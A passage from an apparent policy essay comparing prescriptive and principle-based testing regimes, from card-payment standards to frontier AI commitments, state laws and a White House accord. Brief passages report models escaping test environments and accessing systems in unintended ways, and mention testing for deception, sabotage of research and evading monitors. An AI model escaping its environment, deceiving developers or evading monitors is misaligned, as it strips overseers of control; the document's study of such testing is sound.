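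A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA had reported in its inventory that monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was unfinished. FedScoop could spot the difference because NASA had to report on each practice separately. If NASA had only had to make a general promise to use AI responsibly, the journalists would have had nothing to compare with the spokesperson's answer.

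Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from testing. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant that drafts emails hardly seems high-impact. But the agency that would have to do the testing also decides whether testing is necessary, much as employers in New York do.

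Reclassification may also explain why waivers are so rare. An agency can waive a practice if following it would seriously impede critical operations, but it has to report the waiver. For an agency that wants to avoid a test, changing a system's category draws less attention than publishing a waiver. The only waiver FedScoop describes was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool that it hadn't classed as high-impact.

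The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them from biometric records, so the public knew least about one of the most sensitive systems. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown, and some of these departments may have done the tests without reporting them. But agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, and the only stated consequence of missing the deadline was that an agency should switch off its own system.

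### Scans and penetration tests for card payments

Firms that handle payment cards have had to run prescribed tests for much longer. The card networks' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has 12 requirements, and Requirement 11 is to test security systems. Firms generally have to scan for known weaknesses every three months and commission a yearly penetration test, in which somebody tries to break in. Large merchants need an outside assessor, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. Card networks and banks impose the standard by contract rather than by law, and a merchant that fails to meet it can face charges or lose the ability to take cards.

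The telecoms company Verizon, which also assesses firms against the standard, has published compliance figures for years. According to its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015), 7.5% of companies met every requirement at an interim assessment in 2012, 11.1% in 2013 and 20.0% in 2014. The share peaked at 55.4% in 2016, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems Report Documents Struggle to Protect Card Data*. It fell the following year for the first time in six years, as PYMNTS's *Verizon* reported.

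"Full compliance" is a strict measure. A company with a 95% chance of meeting each of 12 independent requirements has a 54% chance of meeting them all (0.95^12). Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) tracks whether organisations keep their controls in place throughout the yearly cycle, so a firm could pass its annual assessment in March and fall short of full compliance in September because it had skipped a scan.

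Compliance with the testing requirement is low even when measured on its own. It fell from 40% to 33% between 2013 and 2014, while compliance rose for each of the other 11 requirements, by an average of 18 percentage points. The PCI SSC (2015), the council that maintains the standard, repeated the finding in a press release. Since a company can't be fully compliant without testing, full compliance could not have exceeded 33% in 2014.

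Testing was already among the three requirements that firms struggled with most in one of Verizon's early reports, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon report concludes that industry’s compliance with PCI standards remains low*. The problem continued in later reports. Security Management reports that barely half of companies met Requirement 11 in Verizon's 2020 report, and Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) found that only about half of the organisations it surveyed could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications.

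About half of the firms in the Bank of England's survey monitor their AI, under principles that don't specify how often. The similarity to Verizon's earlier figures for card firms is partly a coincidence, because the British firms reported on themselves, while Verizon's figures come from assessments, which are harder to pass. But it is evidence against the idea that firms neglect recurring tests mainly because nobody has told them what to do. Many card firms let the tests lapse even though they had an exact instruction and a contract. Firms seem to find repeated work difficult to sustain under both principles and prescriptive rules.

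The benefit of meeting the standard is also uncertain. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that none of the nearly 300 card breaches the company investigated between 2010 and 2016 involved an organisation that was fully compliant at the time. If 20% of firms were compliant and compliance made no difference, about 60 of those breaches would have involved compliant firms. This gap may overstate the benefit, because investigators look for the control that failed, and finding one makes the firm non-compliant. Verizon also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

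Verizon warns against treating compliance as the goal, and says firms with a broader security programme have a head start over those that focus only on passing. As more companies passed, those that failed lacked a larger share of the controls than before. An average compliance rate would partly hide this group, whose customers' card numbers are presumably the easiest to steal.

### A precise scheme that firms can ignore

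Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies basic protection against common cyber attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access to accounts and protection against malware. Its requirements are specific. For instance, firms must install critical updates within 14 days. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the firm's answers to a questionnaire, while Cyber Essentials Plus requires a tester to examine the firm's systems. The scheme mostly requires protections rather than tests, so it is indirect evidence on AI testing, but it is an example of a precise, voluntary standard with an outside check.

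Few firms have taken up Cyber Essentials. The latest official survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), questioned organisations between August and December 2025. Only 5% of businesses reported adhering to the scheme, according to a company chief executive quoted in IT Brief UK. Respondents may not know exactly what their firm holds, so a count of certificates is a useful check. *Cyber Essentials statistics*, by CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, uses government figures to estimate that 7.38% of small businesses and 1.44% of micro businesses hold a certificate.

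These British figures cover ordinary businesses, many of them tiny, so they can't be compared with the 33% of organisations that named NIST's AI framework as an influence. But the scheme does show that telling firms exactly what to do, and offering to check it, isn't enough to make most of them do it.

A buyer can change that by requiring certification, without any change to the text. Government departments have required the certificate for some contracts since 2014, and private companies can ask the same of their suppliers. Suppose certification costs a small software firm £5,000 in fees and repairs and saves it £2,000 in expected losses. The firm won't get certified unless a customer requires it for a contract worth £50,000 in profit. Larger businesses hold certificates more often. This may be because they bid for more contracts that require one, but they also have more IT staff, so it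 isn't clear how much of the difference is due to buyers.

A bank could use the same leverage on an AI supplier if the supplier needs the contract more than the bank does. A regional software company might agree to a yearly leakage test to keep a large customer, but a big model developer probably wouldn't agree to one for a single building society.

### The regimes side by side

The table adds two principle-based regimes for comparison. Its last column shouldn't be read as a ranking, since each figure measures something different.

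| Regime | What the text fixes | Penalty | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audit | Measure, yearly timing and independent tester | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | An auditor, and the city mainly after complaints | 5% of employers with New York jobs had a findable audit in 2023 |
| US federal minimum practices | Kinds of testing and a deadline | The agency must stop using the system | Mostly the agency, which publishes an inventory | Mixed, with no public update from five large departments |
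| PCI DSS | Tests and how often to run them | Charges or loss of card payments, under contract | An outside assessor, or the firm itself if small | Full compliance of 7.5% in 2012 and 55.4% in 2016, with testing among the weakest areas |
| Cyber Essentials | Specific protections | None, unless a buyer insists | A certification body | 5% of businesses report adhering |
| Treating Customers Fairly | An aim | The regulator's general powers | Supervisors who visited firms | 13% of sampled firms had measures in place by March 2008 |
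| NIST's AI framework | Outcomes | None | Nobody | 33% name it as an influence, with testing unknown |

PCI DSS has the best record of the prescriptive regimes, and it combines exact tests with a commercial penalty and regular outside checks. But the standard was already exact in 2012, when hardly any firms fully complied, so precision alone can't explain the later rise in compliance. Treating Customers Fairly, which had vague wording and demanding supervisors, started almost as badly. Firms may need several years to learn new testing duties, and if so, it would be unfair to judge prescriptive AI rules by New York's first two years.

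Precise wording has more visibly helped outsiders check compliance than it has improved compliance. A class of students could look for New York's audits, and researchers could notice that some of the scores were random numbers. Easier checking is valuable only if somebody does it and can act on the results.

Both AI regimes leave the regulated organisation to decide whether the duty applies. This is less of a problem with card payments, because a shop cannot easily deny that it takes cards. Wright and colleagues recommend basing New York's duty on what a tool does, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. With both changes, an inspector could ask a vendor for its customer list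 and check which customers had filed no audit.

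## What frontier AI developers test and disclose under voluntary commitments

Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts check whether the model could help someone make a known weapon. The company also gave it 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing software flaws, and looked for signs that it could misbehave without its monitors noticing. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, partly to find out whether the model could speed up AI development. No law specified any of these tests. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, lists them along with many others. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

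Frontier AI developers are a clear counterexample to the view that firms skip AI testing because nobody has told them exactly which tests to run. Their promises to governments were general and voluntary, and hardly anyone checked them. NIST's framework has the same weaknesses, and nobody knows how many of its users test anything.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" of new models, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do or help with. They also promised to publish reports that include their safety tests.

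In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, each company had to publish a safety framework, a policy for measuring and responding to dangerous capabilities. Each also had to define which risks it considered "intolerable" and promise not to develop or deploy a model that posed them.

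| Promise | What an outsider can check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models (2023) | Whether outside experts took part, and whether the tests covered five listed subjects | What counts as "significant attention" to a subject |
| Report on new models (2023) | Whether a report exists and includes safety tests | Which releases are significant, and which results it would be responsible to publish |
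| Reward people who find flaws (2023) | Whether a scheme exists | How much to pay, and for which flaws |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Whether it exists and contains thresholds | Which risks are intolerable |
| Hold back models that cross a threshold (2024) | Very little, unless the company publishes its results | Whether a model has crossed the threshold |

The five subjects for red-teaming include cyber capabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. This list is fairly precise for a voluntary text, but the White House did not set a number of testers, a length of access or a pass mark. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

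The scope of the commitments also left gaps. The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company could skip red-teaming a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without breaking its commitment. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that joined in September, fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. The July text also limited red-teaming to "major public releases", so a company could use a stronger model internally for months before the promise applied.

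A promise to publish a safety framework is one of the easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses frameworks from twelve developers, but as of June 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, four of the nine companies in its index. Its reviewers gave these four some credit just for signing related commitments.

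### Sixteen companies with nearly the same text

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

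The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged about 40%. All 16 had signed commitments with almost the same wording, so vague wording can't explain the differences in their scores. Some of the low scorers hardly train models at all, so part of the gap probably comes from holding very different businesses to the same commitments.

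All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is information they also use to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming in every risk area the commitment lists, even though that list is among the more exact passages in the text. The scoring was strict, because a company that covered four areas out of five got the same zero as one that covered none. Still, commercial interests seem to have influenced what companies did more than precise wording did.

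The two researchers doing the scoring initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, and Wang and colleagues give ambiguity in the commitments as a main reason. "Protecting children", for example, can be read in many ways. Meta got the point for working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want companies to publish what they did in a form others can verify. Their scores are good evidence that these changes would make compliance easier to measure, but they can't show that companies would test more, or that the existing commitments increased testing. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the first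 signatories were already running internal red-teaming exercises when they signed.

A low score can also mean that a company kept its work private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The worst average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files that somebody would need to steal in order to copy a model. A company with excellent protection has good reasons not to describe it. (The results section of the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so it can't be higher than about 21%.)

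### Three more recent scorecards

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. For risk assessment, which covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four failed.

The evidence behind the institute's grades shows that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published tests on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them. OpenAI and Meta had published tests on all of these except manipulation, and xAI had published none on AI research. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests for the models it examined from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

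These companies may have run tests without publishing them. Only five of the nine answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and the institute can't verify their answers. It also warns that Chinese companies work under different expectations about voluntary disclosure. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can reconstruct why Meta's testing received a D+ rather than a C-. The institute says it intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies, which is a reasonable aim but also a reason not to rely on the headline grades alone.

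*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on the economy. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. The four companies new to the index can't account for the whole fall, because six of the companies in both editions also lost points, from two at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may have lowered scores (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The fall is therefore poor evidence that companies became that much more secretive.

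The index found that companies usually published results for both capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how well a model does on questions it hasn't seen. If a model got 80 of 100 virology questions right, but had seen 40 of them with answers during training, it might have got only 40 of the 60 new ones right, or 67%.

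IBM scored 95 on this index, far above OpenAI and Anthropic, largely because companies earn points for disclosing many things besides safety tests. Its higher score doesn't mean that it runs more dangerous-capability tests than those two companies do.

Developers disclose less about AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Nearly all of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the researchers excluded tests of those underlying models. A company that builds an agent on Claude might therefore rely on Anthropic's tests, much as British banks rely on vendor assurance. But a model that gives safe answers in a chat window may behave differently when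 it has access to someone's email account.

Staufer and colleagues worked from documents and demonstrations and didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to submit corrections but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some blank entries may therefore reflect tests that companies ran but didn't mention, despite having an easy opportunity to do so.

### Why developers test without instructions

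One reason firms run these tests voluntarily is that the results are useful to them. Anthropic used a set of hacking tasks called CyberGym to assess risk, while Z.ai reported its model's score of 43.2% on the same tasks as a sign of skill. Alignment tests have commercial value too, since customers don't want an agent that lies about finishing its work. In the simple model of a firm's decision, the private benefit of such a test exceeds its cost, so the firm runs it even without a penalty for skipping it.

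Leading developers also have the expertise. They employ people who design measurements of hacking skill, so they didn't need NIST to explain how to do it. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud can train advanced models and so can surely run a public benchmark and publish the result.

Reputation probably helps explain why some companies publish more than others. Wan and colleagues found that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored were in the middle of the transparency index. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, scorecards might raise low-scoring companies to the average without moving any company above it.

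Staff may also affect how much a company tests, because researchers who took a job to make AI safer are likely to run safety tests whether or not a regulator asks them to. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its reviewers criticised xAI's published tests for large gaps. A lack of safety staff could explain those gaps, but a company that cares little about testing would also hire fewer people to do it, so the cause isn't clear.

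Companies may also have expected their promises to turn into law. Officials called the White House commitments a "bridge to regulation", and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations covered the same issues. More recently, five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the institute. Expected regulation is a good explanation for those documents but a weaker one for the earliest tests, which most of the first signatories were already running before they promised the government anything.

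This evidence does not cleanly separate the causes, but the most likely explanation is that self-interest and expertise led to the first tests, while outside pressure had more to do with publishing them. If so, voluntary testing should be weakest where a test delays a release, gives outsiders some control, or might force the company to do something expensive.

### Timing, outside access and thresholds

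Developers have been slow to give outside testers access to their models. Four leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's testing institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, has nonetheless tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

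By 2026, four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index named outside groups that had tested their models before release.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Did they finish before broad internal use? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | British and American government institutes, and specialists including Apollo Research | No | OpenAI must approve results from before release |
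| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Not stated | Google DeepMind writes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Several groups, including Apollo Research and Irregular | Yes | Not stated |

The index's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose when outside testing happened relative to internal use, but the detailed evidence includes an answer for Meta too. OpenAI's answer is more worrying because its outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. That order makes sense if the main danger is a member of the public asking for help with a weapon, but much less if the danger is that the model sabotages the company's own research, because by then it has had weeks to do so. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 could do this.

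Access was also short. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks. Both companies pay at least some of their testers and say that payment doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI reported no financial ties with the two government institutes or with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Running a new hacking test as an outside tester is different from reviewing whether a company ran its own tests properly. The institute found no independent review of the company's own safety evaluations at any of the nine firms. Without such a review, readers have to trust that a company reporting a reassuring result didn't run the test several times and choose the best one. There is no evidence that any of the firms did this, but an auditor would normally check.

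Developers also run or report some tests for one model but not for the next. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Opus 4.6 that measured how much the model helped people with dangerous biology tasks, but ran none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since its report on GPT-5. Skipping an expensive trial may be reasonable when the new model closely resembles the old one, but under a voluntary commitment the company alone makes that judgement.

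Even tests with the same name can differ a lot. In one set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts. Meta reported results on another set for different numbers of attempts, from one to 30. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once rises to 72% with 12 attempts (1 − 0.9^12) and 96% with 30. A rule that required "a hacking test" but didn't fix the number of attempts would let developers report any of these figures. Results from more attempts are probably a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

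Companies have even more discretion over thresholds. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that the model needed stronger protections. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in the same area without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them. xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk tier. The institute's reviewers complained that companies rarely state thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards.

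The weakest commitments concern what happens after a bad result. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic's policy now treats a pause as something to consider, depending partly on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. The companies kept testing while weakening their commitments to act on the results, as one would expect if they benefit from testing but not from pausing.

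### Test results and releases in 2026

Test results can still affect how a developer releases a model. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers judged capabilities like these too serious to release without strong restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. A company loses sales while it keeps its most capable model from the public, so the case suggests that voluntary testing can change what a developer does.

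Anthropic also decided when the safeguards were good enough. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export controls, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. A voluntary commitment gives the government no say in a release, so it had to use a power meant for controlling exports. The Fable 5 order doesn't prove that Anthropic's tests missed anything, since a government may weigh the same risk differently.

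Outsiders know even less about how models affect a company's own research, partly because the models that speed up research may not be on sale. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, partly because the pace of progress hadn't shown a sustained doubling and partly because a company officer judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Outsiders can't examine how Anthropic's staff work the way they can examine a published benchmark.

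One clear advantage of voluntary testing is that a developer can replace a test that has stopped being useful. Opus 4.7 solved an average of 96% of Cybench, a set of 35 hacking puzzles, in a single attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted tests of this kind and started looking for new measures. If a rule had named Cybench, companies could have kept reporting near-perfect scores until the rule was amended, even though those scores no longer helped an inspector tell which of two models posed the greater hacking risk.

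## How precisely frontier AI laws and agreements require testing

None of the main European and American texts on frontier AI names Cybench or any other particular test. They set dates, call for documents and sometimes bring in an outside reviewer, but the developer mostly chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough.

The European Union's rules are the most demanding. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to have testers attack them. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives the details and helps developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of the testing the EU expects. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant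 to only a small number of companies. The Act's testing duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for new models until August 2026 and cannot for older models until August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws. Each law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

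The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary promise of controls and audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
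| **What to test for** | Systemic risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| **Method** | Often at least the state of the art | Developer's choice, described in its framework | Developer's choice, described in its framework | Developer's choice, described in its framework | Not specified |
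| **When** | Throughout the model's life, with a report before release | Report by the time of release | Report by the time of release | Report before release, and a yearly audit from 2028 | During training and use, with an auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| **Who tests or checks** | Developer and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer | Developer | Developer, then an independent auditor | Developer, an internal team and an outside auditor |
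| **Who sees the result** | The AI Office | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | State officials, and the public in redacted form | A committee of the company's board |
| **Largest penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

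The state laws are much more exact about reporting accidents than about testing. Illinois developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could soon die or be badly hurt, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). New York also allows 72 hours and California 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers can set a reporting deadline without knowing much about AI, but to set an equally exact requirement for a biological weapons test, they would have to know what a good test looks like.

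### Held to its own framework

The state laws all require a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

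Suppose a developer's framework promises a trial before each release. A hundred people with no training in biology will plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help, and the developer will hold the model back if the helped group succeeds more than twice as often. In the trial, 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 24 of 50 with it. The ratio is 2.4, so releasing the model would break the framework and therefore the law. The state's lawyers can show this without judging how dangerous a ratio of 2.4 is.

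If the developer had chosen a limit of three, the same release would have been lawful. An outsider can now check whether the developer has met its general duty to manage catastrophic risk, but the developer has decided how much that duty requires.

This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. A rival that promises only to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods" faces far less risk from an investigation, because almost any assessment would satisfy that promise. In the simple model of a firm's decision to test, the developer partly sets its own q, the chance that an examiner judges an omission to be a breach. Publishing the frameworks creates some pressure to be specific, since staff, customers and journalists can see which ones are vague. So far that pressure hasn't been strong enough to make numerical thresholds common.

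Developers can also change their frameworks. California requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The developer with the laboratory trial could therefore raise its limit from two to three. Several companies have already softened their pledges to pause, and a law like California's would have required them to give reasons but wouldn't have stopped them.

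Requiring a developer to follow its own framework is management-based regulation, like requiring American fish processors to write safety plans. Food inspectors often couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one, and the Illinois audit seems likely to have the same problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to independent verification, which is a real change. But the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own framework, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, so a developer that faithfully carried out a weak plan could still get a clean report.

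European developers also write their own frameworks and set their own risk levels, but they have less freedom. Before releasing a model, a developer has to submit a report covering its risk analysis, safeguards and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can then decide that the work falls short of Article 55, even if the developer did everything it had planned.

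The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, but its legislature cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that size won't run an expensive test to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might run one to avoid bad publicity from a lawsuit.

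### The Accord's calendar

The White House Accord uses nearly the same design without the penalty. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The company decides how the controls are intended to operate, so here too the auditor measures the company against its own plan.

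The accord originally had no dates, but the White House and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House says the board committees "will aim" to meet by then too, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

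These dates make the accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and its board could review compliance on 31 January without any audit findings.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier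 AI unanswered.

### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues would also start from general principles, but only if those principles were mandatory and closely overseen, and the accord doesn't meet these conditions. They also want governments to urgently build up the staff and knowledge needed for that oversight.

Their case rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Two concern the state of knowledge. One is that people understand the risks poorly and the risks change quickly, and the other is that many safety practices are at an early stage. Both still look right. Under the accord, companies are to make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links that wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments. A detailed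 rule from 2024 would probably have required companies to test how well a model attacks its assigned target, and that test might easily have missed a model that attacks something else.

Some testing practices have matured faster than others, though. Several developers now run hacking tests routinely, so a regulator could already write some rules about them, such as how many attempts to allow. Schuett and colleagues leave room for early rules of this kind.

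They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. The first assumption is weaker than it was, because outside groups such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute now do serious testing of their own. The second has held up well, given how many companies have weakened their promises to pause. It is also the reason for making the principles mandatory, whereas the accord is based on the opposite view.

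A further assumption is that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. This is easy to accept for companies with over $500 million in revenue, because they can afford lawyers.

The remaining two assumptions are harder to satisfy together. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and the other is that they are better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules. This combination is plausible up to a point. An official who couldn't design a biological weapons test can still see that a developer spent only one afternoon on one. But recognizing that a developer failed to draw out a model's full abilities takes someone who has done that kind of work.

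American states have been slow to hire such people. New York has gone furthest. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and will charge large developers to fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That office could gradually move from principles to rules, as Schuett and colleagues want. In Illinois, developers' risk summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, and the Attorney General enforces the law.

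Third-party audits have also been among the first requirements dropped in negotiations. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that earlier Californian proposals included them but the final law does not. New York dropped them too. Illinois became the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The states have adopted the flexible duties without most of the close oversight, so it would be unfair to blame Schuett and colleagues' approach if the results disappoint. But they acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce. A state that won't pay for expert staff might get more testing from a few crude rules that an ordinary official can check than from principles its staff can't interpret.

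### Should a law name the tests?

Schuett and colleagues worry mainly that specific rules quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. These problems are worse than usual in frontier AI because developers can train a model for the test. They could do so without meaning to cheat, since any questions listed in a law would soon spread across the internet and end up in the training data.

A government can avoid this by keeping its test questions secret. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the federal government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The framework behind the order was also confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. A government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, who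 runs the tests and what happens when a model fails, just as exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not next year's paper.

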